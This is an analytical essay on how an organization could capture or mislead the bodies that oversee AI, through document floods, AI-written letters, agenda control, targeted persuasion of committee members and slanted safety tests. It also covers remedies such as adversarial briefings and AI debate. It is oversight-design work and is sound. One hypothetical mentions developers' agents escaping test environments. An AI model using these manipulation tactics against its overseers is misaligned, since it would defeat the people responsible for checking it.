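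*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes a similar process at US regulatory agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, it must invite comments and answer the significant ones. A company can usually challenge the rule in court only on objections raised at this stage, so it has good reason to raise everything it can think of, at length and in technical detail. The agency, in turn, has good reason to work through it all.

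Wagner, a law professor, blamed Congress and the courts for failing to require any filtering of this material. She called the result information capture, in which a company gains influence because others don't have time to follow the discussion. In a shorter article with the same title, Wagner (2011) added that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to bring agency decisions into the open but have helped make many of them obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

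This account predates AI that writes well, and it concerns agencies that make rules. Inspectors can choose what to read first, which gives them some protection. But they have to show that they considered what the organization gave them, especially if it can contest their findings.

AI has made long, plausible documents very easy to produce. Information Age's *AI Floods Fair Work Claims* (2026) reports a surge in weak claims written with AI at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, whose caseload is projected to rise by 70% over three years. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, found that such claims often look legally plausible but lack substance, although he also saw benefits for people who could not otherwise have brought a case. The commission decided to make applicants declare their use of AI. These applicants only want their own cases heard, and a party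 that wanted to overload the tribunal could presumably do so more easily.

Parliamentary committees have received similar material. In 2026, Guardian Australia examined submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries and found AI-written ones that cited nonexistent studies. Shorouk News' *مراجع وهمية بأسماء باحثين حقيقيين* (2026) reports at least 39 submissions with apparently invented references. Over 100 contained links with a ChatGPT tag. Some of the material reached the committees' own reports, according to AGI's *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026).

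One submission to an inquiry into domestic violence and suicide cited a nonexistent paper by the psychologist Divna Haslam and misrepresented her team's findings. The firm that wrote it said it had used AI in its research and had corrected the errors in a later version, but had failed to upload that version in time. Such references have also become harder to check. When the journalists searched for some of them, Google's AI summary described the papers as if they were real, sometimes citing the submission itself as the source.

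In an earlier case, the Australian Parliament had to withdraw a published submission because it contained false, AI-generated information about a third party. Senator Richard Colbeck told a hearing about the case and asked how much committee secretariats can check, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*.

The people involved in these cases seem to have been careless rather than trying to steer a committee, but the cases show how much gets past committee staff. Staff can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but they have no equally easy way to detect skewed emphasis in a long submission with accurate references.

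AI also makes reading easier. An inspector with a reliable AI of her own could have it search all 60,000 pages for failed tests, so the ease of producing text need not favor the organization. METR's staff used AI this way at OpenAI, but the model was OpenAI's own, and they could not check all of its work.

### AI-written letters to legislators

Legislators have little time and decide what to take up partly by looking at their mail. Writing a letter used to take some effort, so many letters on one subject were a fair sign that constituents cared about it. The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds* reports that Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, pointed to several studies in which letters and emails influenced the agenda.

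In 2020, Kreps and her colleague Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could imitate this mail, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent about 7,200 state legislators four to five emails each, 32,398 in total, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

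Kreps and Kriner counted replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer a message it recognized as fake. Legislators answered the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. Reply rates were virtually the same on gun control and health care. The AI's rate was slightly higher on education, though that could have been chance, and about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

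Some offices noticed the fakes. One letter began with a woman's name but described the writer as a single father. Legislators from small districts said they could spot a fake because they didn't recognize the name or because the letter mentioned nothing local. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. It also did not measure whether the letters changed a legislator's agenda, and a reply from an office may be a form letter that an intern sent.

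A flood of public comments in 2017 was much easier to detect than one written by an AI, which can word every comment differently. The US Federal Communications Commission had asked for comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received 21.7 million. A campaign against the rule generated more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported the rule generated another 7 million with a script. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38%.

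An organization could steer legislators without lying by having its AI help thousands of real employees, customers and suppliers write to their representatives. Each letter would be different and, unlike a letter from an invented constituent, would express a view its sender held. Legislators would still overestimate how much people cared, at least until they learned that a letter now takes a minute to write. They would then have reason to discount all letters, including those from people who had written their own.

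### Free help for members who already agree

Political scientists have repeatedly found that lobbyists concentrate on their allies, rather than on the undecided legislators they would be expected to target if they mainly changed minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists do this because giving sympathetic legislators research, political intelligence and labor lets those legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

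In their theory, a legislator has to work to influence policy, but her office has limited time. She cares about several issues, some more than others, while a lobbyist specializes in a few. Suppose her office has 40 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI policy. A lobbyist gives her research on AI that saves 8 hours. If she divides the saved time in the same proportions as the rest, AI policy gets only 2 more hours and her other issues get 6. A legislator whose office already spends 30 of its 40 hours on AI policy would put 6 of the saved hours into it. The lobbyist therefore does best by helping his strongest allies.

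A lobbyist can get more from his help by making it depend on the member's own effort. For example, he might suggest an amendment and offer to work out the details with one of her assistants, who then has to drop other work. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, which a government pays only if the recipient also puts in money. They expect lobbyists to favor members who get the most done, such as committee leaders, who have more staff and more control over the agenda.

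The theory explains a pattern that puzzled earlier researchers, but it doesn't make persuasion irrelevant. Other studies have found that lobbyists also approach legislators near the middle, and Hall and Deardorff present their theory as a complement to theories of persuasion.

An organization under oversight could use the same method. Its AI could write speeches, amendments, questions for hearings and replies to critics for every friendly member. The organization would not need to change these members' minds or lie to them. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress and that attempts to deceive legislators are uncommon. The main effect would be on how members spend their time, because the organization's allies would be better prepared than its critics and would propose more.

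Critics can get help too. In 2008, Hall and Miler applied the theory to legislators who challenge government agencies. Challenging an agency takes a lot of effort, and legislators have little capacity or incentive to do it, so lobbyists who dislike what the agency is doing help them. Similarly, a rival developer or a campaign group could supply an organization's critics with questions. General-purpose AI also lets every office produce a first draft with little effort, so the organization's advantage would be greatest where a good draft depends on private records or on knowing how its systems work.

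Legislators have begun to draft with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, found members and staff of the US Congress using it for speeches, amendments and hearing questions. The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill that still contained the words "Claude responded." One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write their questions. In South Dakota, where state senators have no full-time staff, one senator uses AI to research policy and write legislation.

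The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. Its rules forbid staff to let AI finalize legislation, but most of the staff who spoke to the journalists did not know the rules. Nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

Congress oversees the companies that make these chatbots. If a committee asked a company's model which witnesses to call about that company, small biases in the model's answers could affect what the committee heard. The investigation reported no such bias. Copilot's refusal to criticize parties or politicians was a deliberate guardrail, but it shows that a supplier can build political limits into a legislature's tools.

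AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* predicts that AI's influence on lobbying, and perhaps on voting, will grow significantly. The use of AI for drafting makes this plausible, but there is still no documented case of an organization using AI to steer the legislators who oversee that organization.

### Who writes the proposal

Help with drafting is most valuable when members must accept or reject a draft as it stands. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes such votes. Its typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. Voters can approve his figure or reject it and get one set by law, but they cannot propose another.

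The same reasoning applies to a vote on how strictly to regulate AI. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100 and the present rule is at 20. The median member wants 60, and as many of her colleagues want a stricter rule than that as want a weaker one. The drafter, perhaps a committee chair who relies on the organization's text, wants 30. The organization might accept 30 because a modest rule would give it legal certainty. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to what she wants.

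If members can only accept or reject the draft, the drafter proposes 30. The median member's preferred rule is 30 points from the proposal and 40 from the present rule, so she votes yes. So does everyone who wants a stricter rule than she does, and the proposal passes. If members can amend the draft freely, someone will move to replace 30 with 60. The amendment passes, and no further change can win a majority. The resulting rule is twice as strict, although the members' preferences are the same in both cases.

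The drafter's power also depends on what happens if his proposal fails. If the present rule were at 40, the median member would reject a proposal of 30, and the drafter could do no better than leave the rule alone.

| Rule if the proposal fails | Proposals the median member would accept | Result when the drafter wants 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 100 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 80 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 |
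| 80 | 40 to 80 | 40 |

The drafter gains most when the fallback is far from what the majority wants. Even a very strict fallback can help him, because members who think 80 is excessive will settle for 40. (The table assumes that indifferent members vote yes.) Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar conclusion about school budgets. Most voters may be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them, because he can then no longer threaten them with no school budget at all. In Oregon, for example, the fallback depended on what each district had spent in 1916.

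Parliaments sometimes hold votes without amendments. In 1995, members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to a budget, but the prime minister made the vote on the budget a vote of confidence, and it passed without the amendments.

Romer and Rosenthal considered the crucial feature of their model to be the "barriers to entry" that stop others from formulating alternatives. A ban on amendments is one such barrier, and a lack of expertise could be another. Members may have the right to propose a rule at 60, but they can't use that right if only the organization knows how to write a workable test for sabotage at that level. This point about expertise is an inference from the model. Better AI could lower the barrier by helping members write their own text.

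The model is much simpler than a real parliament. It covers a single vote, the drafter knows what everyone wants, and members vote independently and do not trade votes. Rosenthal later conceded in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it imposes "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The drafter can also lose if he misjudges the members. If the fallback is 80 and he thinks the median member wants 60, he would propose 40. But if she really wants 65, she will vote no and he will be left with 80. An AI that estimated members' positions from their speeches and past votes might help him avoid such mistakes.

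A drafter who can make several proposals in a row may have more power than the one in Romer and Rosenthal's model. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analyzed an agenda setter who can follow each vote with a new proposal. The setter gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial policy was, even though voters foresee what she will do and she cannot commit to later proposals.

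Their result requires, roughly, that the setter can always find a change that both she and some majority prefer. This condition fails when proposals differ only in strictness. With the rule at 50, the majority would reject any change that a drafter who wants 30 would like. The condition is easier to satisfy when a package covers many issues, such as testing, secrecy and inspectors' budgets, because the setter can then offer one group of members more of what they want in exchange for something another group values. The result also assumes that nobody else can make proposals, but in most parliaments other members can.

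## How persuading a few members changes a vote

An organization that controls the wording of a proposal may not need to change anyone's mind. If it does need to, and the vote is close, persuading one or two members may be enough. Experiments on AI persuasion have measured average shifts in opinion across thousands of people, and the same shift can matter much more in a committee than in an electorate.

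Suppose 45% of a million voters support a proposal and 55% oppose it. About 50,000 opponents would have to switch for it to pass. Even if 48% of the opponents who talked with an AI switched, a campaign would need more than 100,000 conversations. In a committee of nine with four members in favor and five opposed, the campaign would need only one member to switch, and its AI could talk with all five opponents in an afternoon.

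The organization can also concentrate on the opponents who seem least committed, and it can try again after a defeat. If it made five independent attempts, each with a one-in-five chance of winning the missing vote, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 67%. The real chance is probably lower, since a member who has resisted four times is likely to be harder to persuade than average.

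### A committee of nine

In the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the position after talking with the AI, against 24 to 34% after talking with human persuaders. Suppose each of the committee's five opponents independently has a 48% chance of being persuaded by the AI, and the four supporters keep their positions. The proposal fails only if all five opponents resist, which has a probability of 0.52^5, or about 4%, so it passes about 96% of the time.

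| Votes needed | Opponents who must switch | Chance after AI | Chance after human persuaders | Chance after AI if all five react alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 96% | 75–87% | 48% |
| 6 | 2 | 79% | 35–55% | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 46% | 9–22% | 48% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.5% | under 1% | 48% |

If only one member has to switch, a human persuader would probably succeed too, so AI adds relatively little. Its advantage is larger when several members have to switch. If seven votes are needed, the organization is at least twice as likely to win with AI as with any of the human groups.

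These figures are illustrations and probably overstate what would happen in a real committee. The participants were paid members of the public who had nothing at stake and answered right after the conversation, whereas committee members may have public positions to defend. The shares also include some people who would have changed their answers without being persuaded. Others may have started just below the middle of the scale, where a small shift counts as a conversion.

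If only 10% of opponents switched, the organization would win the one vote it needs 41% of the time, but it would win three votes less than 1% of the time. Even weak persuasion is therefore a threat when a closely divided committee decides by simple majority, while requiring seven votes offers much more protection.

Differences in how likely each member is to switch also matter. If each of the five has a 20% chance of switching, the organization gets at least one vote 67% of the time and at least three 6% of the time. If three of them never switch and the other two each have a 50% chance, the average chance is still 20%, but the organization gets at least one vote 75% of the time and never gets three.

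However, a high threshold helps the organization when the overseers need the votes. Suppose opening an investigation takes seven votes and exactly seven members want one. The organization then has to win over only one of them to block it, and at the 48% rate it would win over at least one 99% of the time. Requiring a large majority therefore protects oversight only if the rule applies to approvals the organization wants, and not to investigations or objections.

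### When members make the same mistake

Members of a committee usually read the same report and hear the same witnesses, so they are unlikely to decide independently. In the extreme case, shown in the last column of the table, a briefing persuades either all five opponents or none. The organization's chance of getting at least one vote falls from 96% to 48%, but its chance of getting all five rises from 2.5% to 48%. Shared material can therefore remove the protection a high threshold would otherwise give.

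Members also follow one another. *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Niskanen Center, 2022) reports that when political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators, the effect spread to their office mates. Christian Fong, another political scientist, found that when legislators moved to new committees mid-term, their usual collaborators began voting with them more often on those committees' subjects. Following an informed colleague is often sensible, but it also allows someone who persuades one respected member to win several votes.

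An AI can also pose as a fellow listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI argue for healthier eating to 480 people in Japan. Some of them faced it alongside a second AI that at first raised objections. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded in the third exchange than when it was absent, and less when it stayed unconvinced. The result suggests that one visible skeptic may help others resist persuasion, though eating habits are very different from parliamentary votes.

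Correlated mistakes also weaken a well-known argument for large panels. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 73% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. By this argument, an assembly of hundreds should be much harder to mislead than a small inspectorate.

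A secret ballot doesn't make errors independent. People who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts or methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). The entry describes it as plausible that larger groups tend to decide better, but rejects the conclusion that very large groups become infallible.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when every vote depends on one body of evidence, the group's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading as the group grows. That chance is usually below 100%, so a decision may require more certainty than any number of jurors can provide.

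Suppose the organization's evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. Each member judges correctly 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% when it is misleading, or 62% overall. A majority vote of nine members is then right 74% of the time. With 101 members the figure is about 80%, and adding more members can't raise it above that. If each member were still right 62% of the time but their errors were independent, nine members would reach the right decision 77% of the time and 101 members 99%.

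When the evidence is misleading, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In such cases, one member would be right 30% of the time, but a majority vote of nine members would be right only 10% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 almost never. An organization that chooses the evidence can make such cases more common. If its evidence misled in 40% of cases, the largest assembly could be right at most 60% of the time. New members help far more if they bring information from other sources.

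Members may also neglect what they already know when they hear an expert. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time and each of nine members, on private information alone, is right 60% of the time. If the members judge independently, their majority is right 73% of the time, so the committee does worse if everyone follows the expert. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) tested committees in which everyone saw expert information that was more accurate than each member's own. They called hearing such opinions a "double-edged sword" for collective decisions.

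### A different majority for each message

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, seeing a test that the organization designed never leaves a single overseer who reasons perfectly worse off by her own standard. But *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extended the model to a group that approves or rejects a proposal, and found that truthful information could leave every member worse off.

Their example can be put in terms of a joint AI laboratory. Delegates from three countries vote on whether to build it, and each country is equally likely to be the host. The host would gain 1.1 and the other two would lose 1 each. Without more information, each delegate expects their country to lose 0.3 and votes no. If a study identified the host, the other two delegates would still vote no.

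The organization instead commissions a study that rules out one country and reveals nothing else. The other two delegates now each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so they vote yes and outvote the third. The laboratory always wins approval, although each delegate expected to lose 0.3 from it before the study, so all three are worse off on average than if the study had never taken place.

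Members can also lose when they would all agree if they knew the facts. Suppose an organization submits 90 AI systems to a three-member panel, of which 30 are safe, 30 leak private data and 30 sabotage their users' work. Each member values approving a safe system at 1 and wants to reject the others. Member A counts approving a leaking system as a loss of 0.4 and approving a sabotaging one as a loss of 5. Member B counts approving a leaking system as a loss of 5 and approving a sabotaging one as a loss of 0.4. Member C counts approving either as a loss of 0.4.

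For each system, the organization's test correctly rules out one of two faults and doesn't check for the other. Of the safe systems, half get a report ruling out the first fault and half get one ruling out the second.

| Report on the system | Safe | Leaking | Sabotaging | Members who vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not sabotage | 15 | 30 | 0 | A and C |
| It does not leak | 15 | 0 | 30 | B and C |

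For the systems in the first row, A expects a gain of 15 from the safe ones and a loss of 12 from the leaking ones, so she votes yes. B reasons the same way about the second row. All 90 pass by two votes to one, including the 60 that every member would have rejected if she had known about the fault. A and B would each have preferred to reject all 90 systems.

If the panel had to be unanimous, each report would have to satisfy both A and B. Even with the test that suited it best, the organization could get only about 41 systems approved, roughly 11 of them faulty. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that under unanimity no member is worse off for receiving the organization's information. In a committee of nine that decides by simple majority, at least five members gain nothing from it or are worse off.

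Unanimity may block proposals that most members would rightly approve. Alonso and Câmara find that members who rank the possible situations in the same order, and would agree if they knew the facts, all do at least as well under unanimity as under any other rule. When members want different things, the best threshold can differ from member to member, and under unanimity a single stubborn member can block any proposal. Even so, if a proposal would fail without the organization's information, most members do at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority rule.

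A panel could avoid the problem by refusing to approve any system without a test that fully reveals whether it is safe, but it may not keep to that rule. If the organization offers a very informative test that falls slightly short, a majority may still want to approve the system once the result is in, and the organization can anticipate this. Alonso and Câmara doubt that a minority could prove in court that a test had not been informative enough, whereas it is easy to check how many members voted yes. A treaty might reduce this difficulty by naming the tests that an organization has to run.

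The organization can get the same result by choosing who speaks for it. In an extension of their model, Alonso and Câmara let the politician show the facts to an endorser whose views are publicly known. The politician's best endorser favors the proposal less than the politician does but more than the voters do. Overseers who hear a moderately sympathetic outside expert should therefore ask who chose that expert.

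These models give the persuader considerable advantages, since it knows exactly what each member wants and members cannot order another test. In the example with 90 systems, B could stop the scheme by insisting on a test for leaks whenever a report covered only sabotage. The models don't depend on AI, though AI could help an organization design reports to match members' preferences.

Advice can also harm voters without a public test. *Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg, 2015) shows that an expert who has private information and talks to voters before they decide can lower every voter's expected welfare. This is possible under any voting rule that allows preference cycles, in which a group prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but also Z to X. Majority voting allows such cycles when members weigh several issues differently.

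*Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017) applies similar reasoning to lobbyists, who can craft different messages for different winning coalitions. When access is costly, a lobbyist prefers to inform allies, who can then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. Hall and Deardorff explained lobbyists' preference for allies as a way to provide them with free work, but lobbying allies may also help change other legislators' minds. In Schnakenberg's model, the lobbying leaves legislators worse off on average.

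*The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017) compared three remedies for harmful persuasion by experts. A body could limit experts to endorsing or opposing a proposal, encourage competition between them, or consider one issue at a time. None removed harmful persuasion completely, but limiting experts to a simple endorsement avoided the worst manipulation while keeping some of the benefit of their information. Inspectors could hardly do their work with only a yes or no from the organization they inspect, so this remedy suits a final recommendation to an assembly better than an inspection.

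### From opinions to votes

All these calculations assume that a member who changes her mind also changes her vote. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on political actions give some reason to doubt this. British adults talked with an AI for seven minutes on average and were then asked to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website.

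The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organization behind the petition about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. The AI had less effect on a task that took more effort. Participants could raise money by clicking up to 100 times, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 times more on average. That difference was not statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

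The correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily have been missed. But giving people information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes and was the least effective strategy for getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 for letting the AI combine all the methods.

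The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the people it got to sign were mainly existing supporters. The organization could use this second effect to get its supporters to attend, speak and put forward motions. Suppose two opponents on the committee of nine miss a meeting and the rules count only the votes cast. If all four supporters attend, they win four to three, although no member has changed her mind.

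Participants in these experiments had no party that could punish them for switching. Party discipline would deter some members and change whom the organization has to persuade. Suppose the five opponents in the committee belong to a party of three and a party of two, and each party votes as its leader decides. If each leader has a 48% chance of switching, the organization gets a simple majority 73% of the time instead of 96%. But its chance of reaching seven votes is 48%, because it now needs to persuade only the leader of the larger party.

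Voters can hold a member to account only if they know how she voted and care about the subject. Few people are likely to follow a vote on how long a developer must test a model. If a member does have to justify changing her vote, the organization can give her an explanation that uses only true findings.

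## Adversarial briefings

In an adversarial briefing, an opponent has to present the findings that an explanation leaves out. Without them, an explanation that uses only true findings is hard to fault.

Governments and courts have long used versions of adversarial briefing. In most European countries, a spending ministry argues for a larger budget and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut it. No AI inspectorate appears to have tried it, so the case for it rests on economic theory, experiments with AI debaters and the record of older institutions.

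### How a briefing could run

Suppose an organization asks an oversight board for permission to deploy a new AI system. A briefing could have five steps.

1. The organization files its case, with a list of every test it ran and every incident it recorded, including those its case does not mention. A named official signs the list and answers for its completeness.

2. The opponent receives the list, can demand any item on it and can run the system itself. If some material is too secret for the whole board, the opponent and a few cleared members see it, and the opponent can argue that the others should see more.

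3. The opponent files a reply no longer than the organization's case. It makes the best argument against deployment and states which of the organization's claims it accepts.

4. The organization answers, and the opponent replies once more. Half of the members read the organization's papers first and half read the opponent's. Both sides then speak for equal time at a hearing and question each other.

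5. Before members talk to one another, each writes down which claim the decision depends on, what evidence supports it, what the opponent's best objection is and why it succeeds or fails. Each also notes any evidence she asked for and did not get. Then the members discuss their answers and vote.

The opponent should be a standing public office, and the organization should have no part in choosing that office's head, because it would be tempted to pick a mild opponent.

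### When the overseer believes what she is shown

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties gives a decision maker all the relevant facts. In its model, the parties can withhold facts but not fake them. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what facts should exist and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can assume that whatever a party withholds is as unfavorable to that party as possible. An unsophisticated one concludes nothing from what is missing.

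Competition can protect even an unsophisticated decision maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If an organization hands over four favorable audits and withholds a fifth, an unsophisticated inspector will conclude that all is well. But an opponent that also has the fifth audit will show it to her, so she sees all five even though she never suspected that one was missing.

This depends on the opponent having the evidence. If only the organization has the fifth audit, the opponent cannot reveal it, and the inspector may feel safer than before because she has heard both sides.

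The parties must also disagree about the issue being decided. Suppose the opponent is a rival developer whose agents have escaped from their test environments too. Both companies would lose from stricter containment rules, so neither has a reason to mention the escapes. This is a reason to prefer a public office to a competitor as the opponent. Milgrom and Roberts also found that in some settings, competition works only if the decision maker is also skeptical, so an opponent does not replace trained inspectors.

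### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

A board could instead hire one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two advocates can be easier to motivate. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that the board cannot verify how hard anyone searched, so it can only tie rewards to its own decision. If one investigator finds evidence for both sides, the evidence cancels out and the decision stays where it was, so the reward is the same as for finding nothing.

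Suppose an investigator has a 50% chance of finding reasons to tighten a rule when he looks for them, and an independent 50% chance of finding reasons to loosen it. The board changes the rule only if the evidence points one way, and it pays him a bonus if the rule changes. If he searches on one side, he has a 50% chance of the bonus. If he searches on both, he finds evidence for exactly one side half the time, so his chance is still 50%. Even a large bonus therefore gives him no reason to do the second search.

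Now suppose the board hires two advocates and pays each only if the rule moves in that advocate's direction. When both search, each has a 25% chance of being the only one to find evidence. A bonus of four times the cost of searching is then enough to make both search.

The incentive weakens quickly if the organization controls the evidence. If the opponent's chance of finding something drops from 50% to 10%, her chance of the bonus drops to 5%, and the bonus would have to be 20 times the cost of her search to make searching worthwhile. If she cannot reach the evidence at all, no bonus is large enough.

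The argument also assumes that people search only when the outcome affects their reward. A salaried inspector who cares about her work may look for evidence on both sides anyway. The result is therefore a stronger case against relying on hired consultants than against professional inspectorates.

Beniers and colleagues studied whether the advocates should search at the same time. If they do and one finds strong evidence early, the other can no longer win and may stop looking unless the decision maker also rewards a draw. If they search in turn, the decision maker can base the second advocate's reward on what the first found. This requires smaller rewards, but it either takes longer or leaves less time for each search. This finding supports having the organization file first and judging the opponent by whether the reply exposes something important.

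### When more persuaders mean more information

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) analyzed persuaders who choose what information to produce. They found that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed. They also identified the condition under which competing persuaders always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each must be able to add any further information to whatever the others reveal.

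Their companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), examines a setting that meets this condition. Every persuader can run any test at no cost, and the decision maker sees which tests they ran. In this setting, more competition never makes the results less informative. Two persuaders with directly opposed interests reveal everything, provided that their payoffs are suitably nonlinear in the decision maker's beliefs, as they are when she can only approve or reject.

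In the earlier example of a slanted safety test, 60 systems passed and 30 of them were safe, just enough to meet the overseer's 50% threshold. Suppose an opponent that wants as many rejections as possible can also run tests. If it identifies just one of the safe systems, the overseer approves that one. But only 29 of the remaining 59 are safe, or 49%, so she rejects all 59.

The organization can win back some approvals only by revealing more about those 59. The opponent can respond with another test, and neither side has reason to stop until the tests show exactly which systems are safe. The overseer then approves the 30 safe systems and rejects the rest, although neither side wanted that outcome.

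A laboratory experiment gives some support to the theory. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single persuader with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The single persuader used a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the receiver followed the persuader's suggestions. The two competitors revealed more information in total.

An opponent outside the organization may not be able to run every test it wants, because it needs access to the system, the computing power to run it, and people who know how to look for sabotage. If it has only the organization's published summaries, it cannot add much to them, and the theory no longer guarantees that competition helps.

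### When one side can outlast the other

These models barely cover an opponent with a smaller budget or a weaker AI. *The War of Information* (Pesendorfer, 2006) models two advocates who supply truthful but costly information to an initially undecided decision maker. Whichever side she currently thinks is less likely to be right must supply more information or give up. At the end, she chooses the side she thinks is more likely to be right.

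The formulas in the model give the following results, depending on how long each side holds out.

| Organization gives up when belief in its case falls to | Opponent gives up when belief in its case falls to | Organization wins | Overseer decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 66% |
| 1% | 40% | 83% | 67% |

When the opponent gives up early, the overseer often decides on little evidence. More effort by the organization hardly helps her, but an opponent as persistent as the organization would raise her accuracy from 66% to 90%.

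Pesendorfer finds that when the gap is this wide, raising the stronger side's costs improves decisions, because that side gives up sooner and the weaker one holds out longer. The best burden of proof also favors the weaker side. A board could apply both ideas by charging the organization for the opponent's work and requiring it to prove that a system is safe. Limiting how much text each side may submit could also help, since AI lost its lead over coached champion debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

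All the information in this model is unbiased, so the results don't cover an organization that withholds evidence. They apply to a contest in which the sides have the same access to information but some have more resources than others.

### Competing political arguments

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), a study that predates persuasive AI, Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments about limits on urban growth and about a hate group's right to hold a rally. Arguments that people considered strong moved opinion when heard alone, but the effects largely canceled out when people heard strong arguments from both sides. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it.

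This is encouraging if the aim is to stop one side from dominating. But a strong argument in these experiments was one that people found convincing, so the results do not show that the true side gains. In later work, Chong and Druckman found that when people heard both sides at different times, many gave more weight to the side they heard last. An opponent who speaks weeks after the organization may therefore shift the balance without correcting it, which is a reason to hear both sides in one sitting.

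### From AI debate to human judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of debate and describes their results as mixed. Short debates about a text did not help judges when the participants lacked full access to it. Later studies found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One of these studies, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues,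 2024), found that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Overseers would usually be in the first of these situations, since they know less than the organization does. But the debates helped when the debaters could read the text, and an opponent without the organization's files would be in a worse position than those debaters.

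Two recent studies compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the right answer about half the time. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, and could question the AI debaters or adviser over three rounds. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across several experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In their debates, each side wrote at most 100 words per turn.

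| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies. The gain in the second is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below 50% and random guessing would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%.

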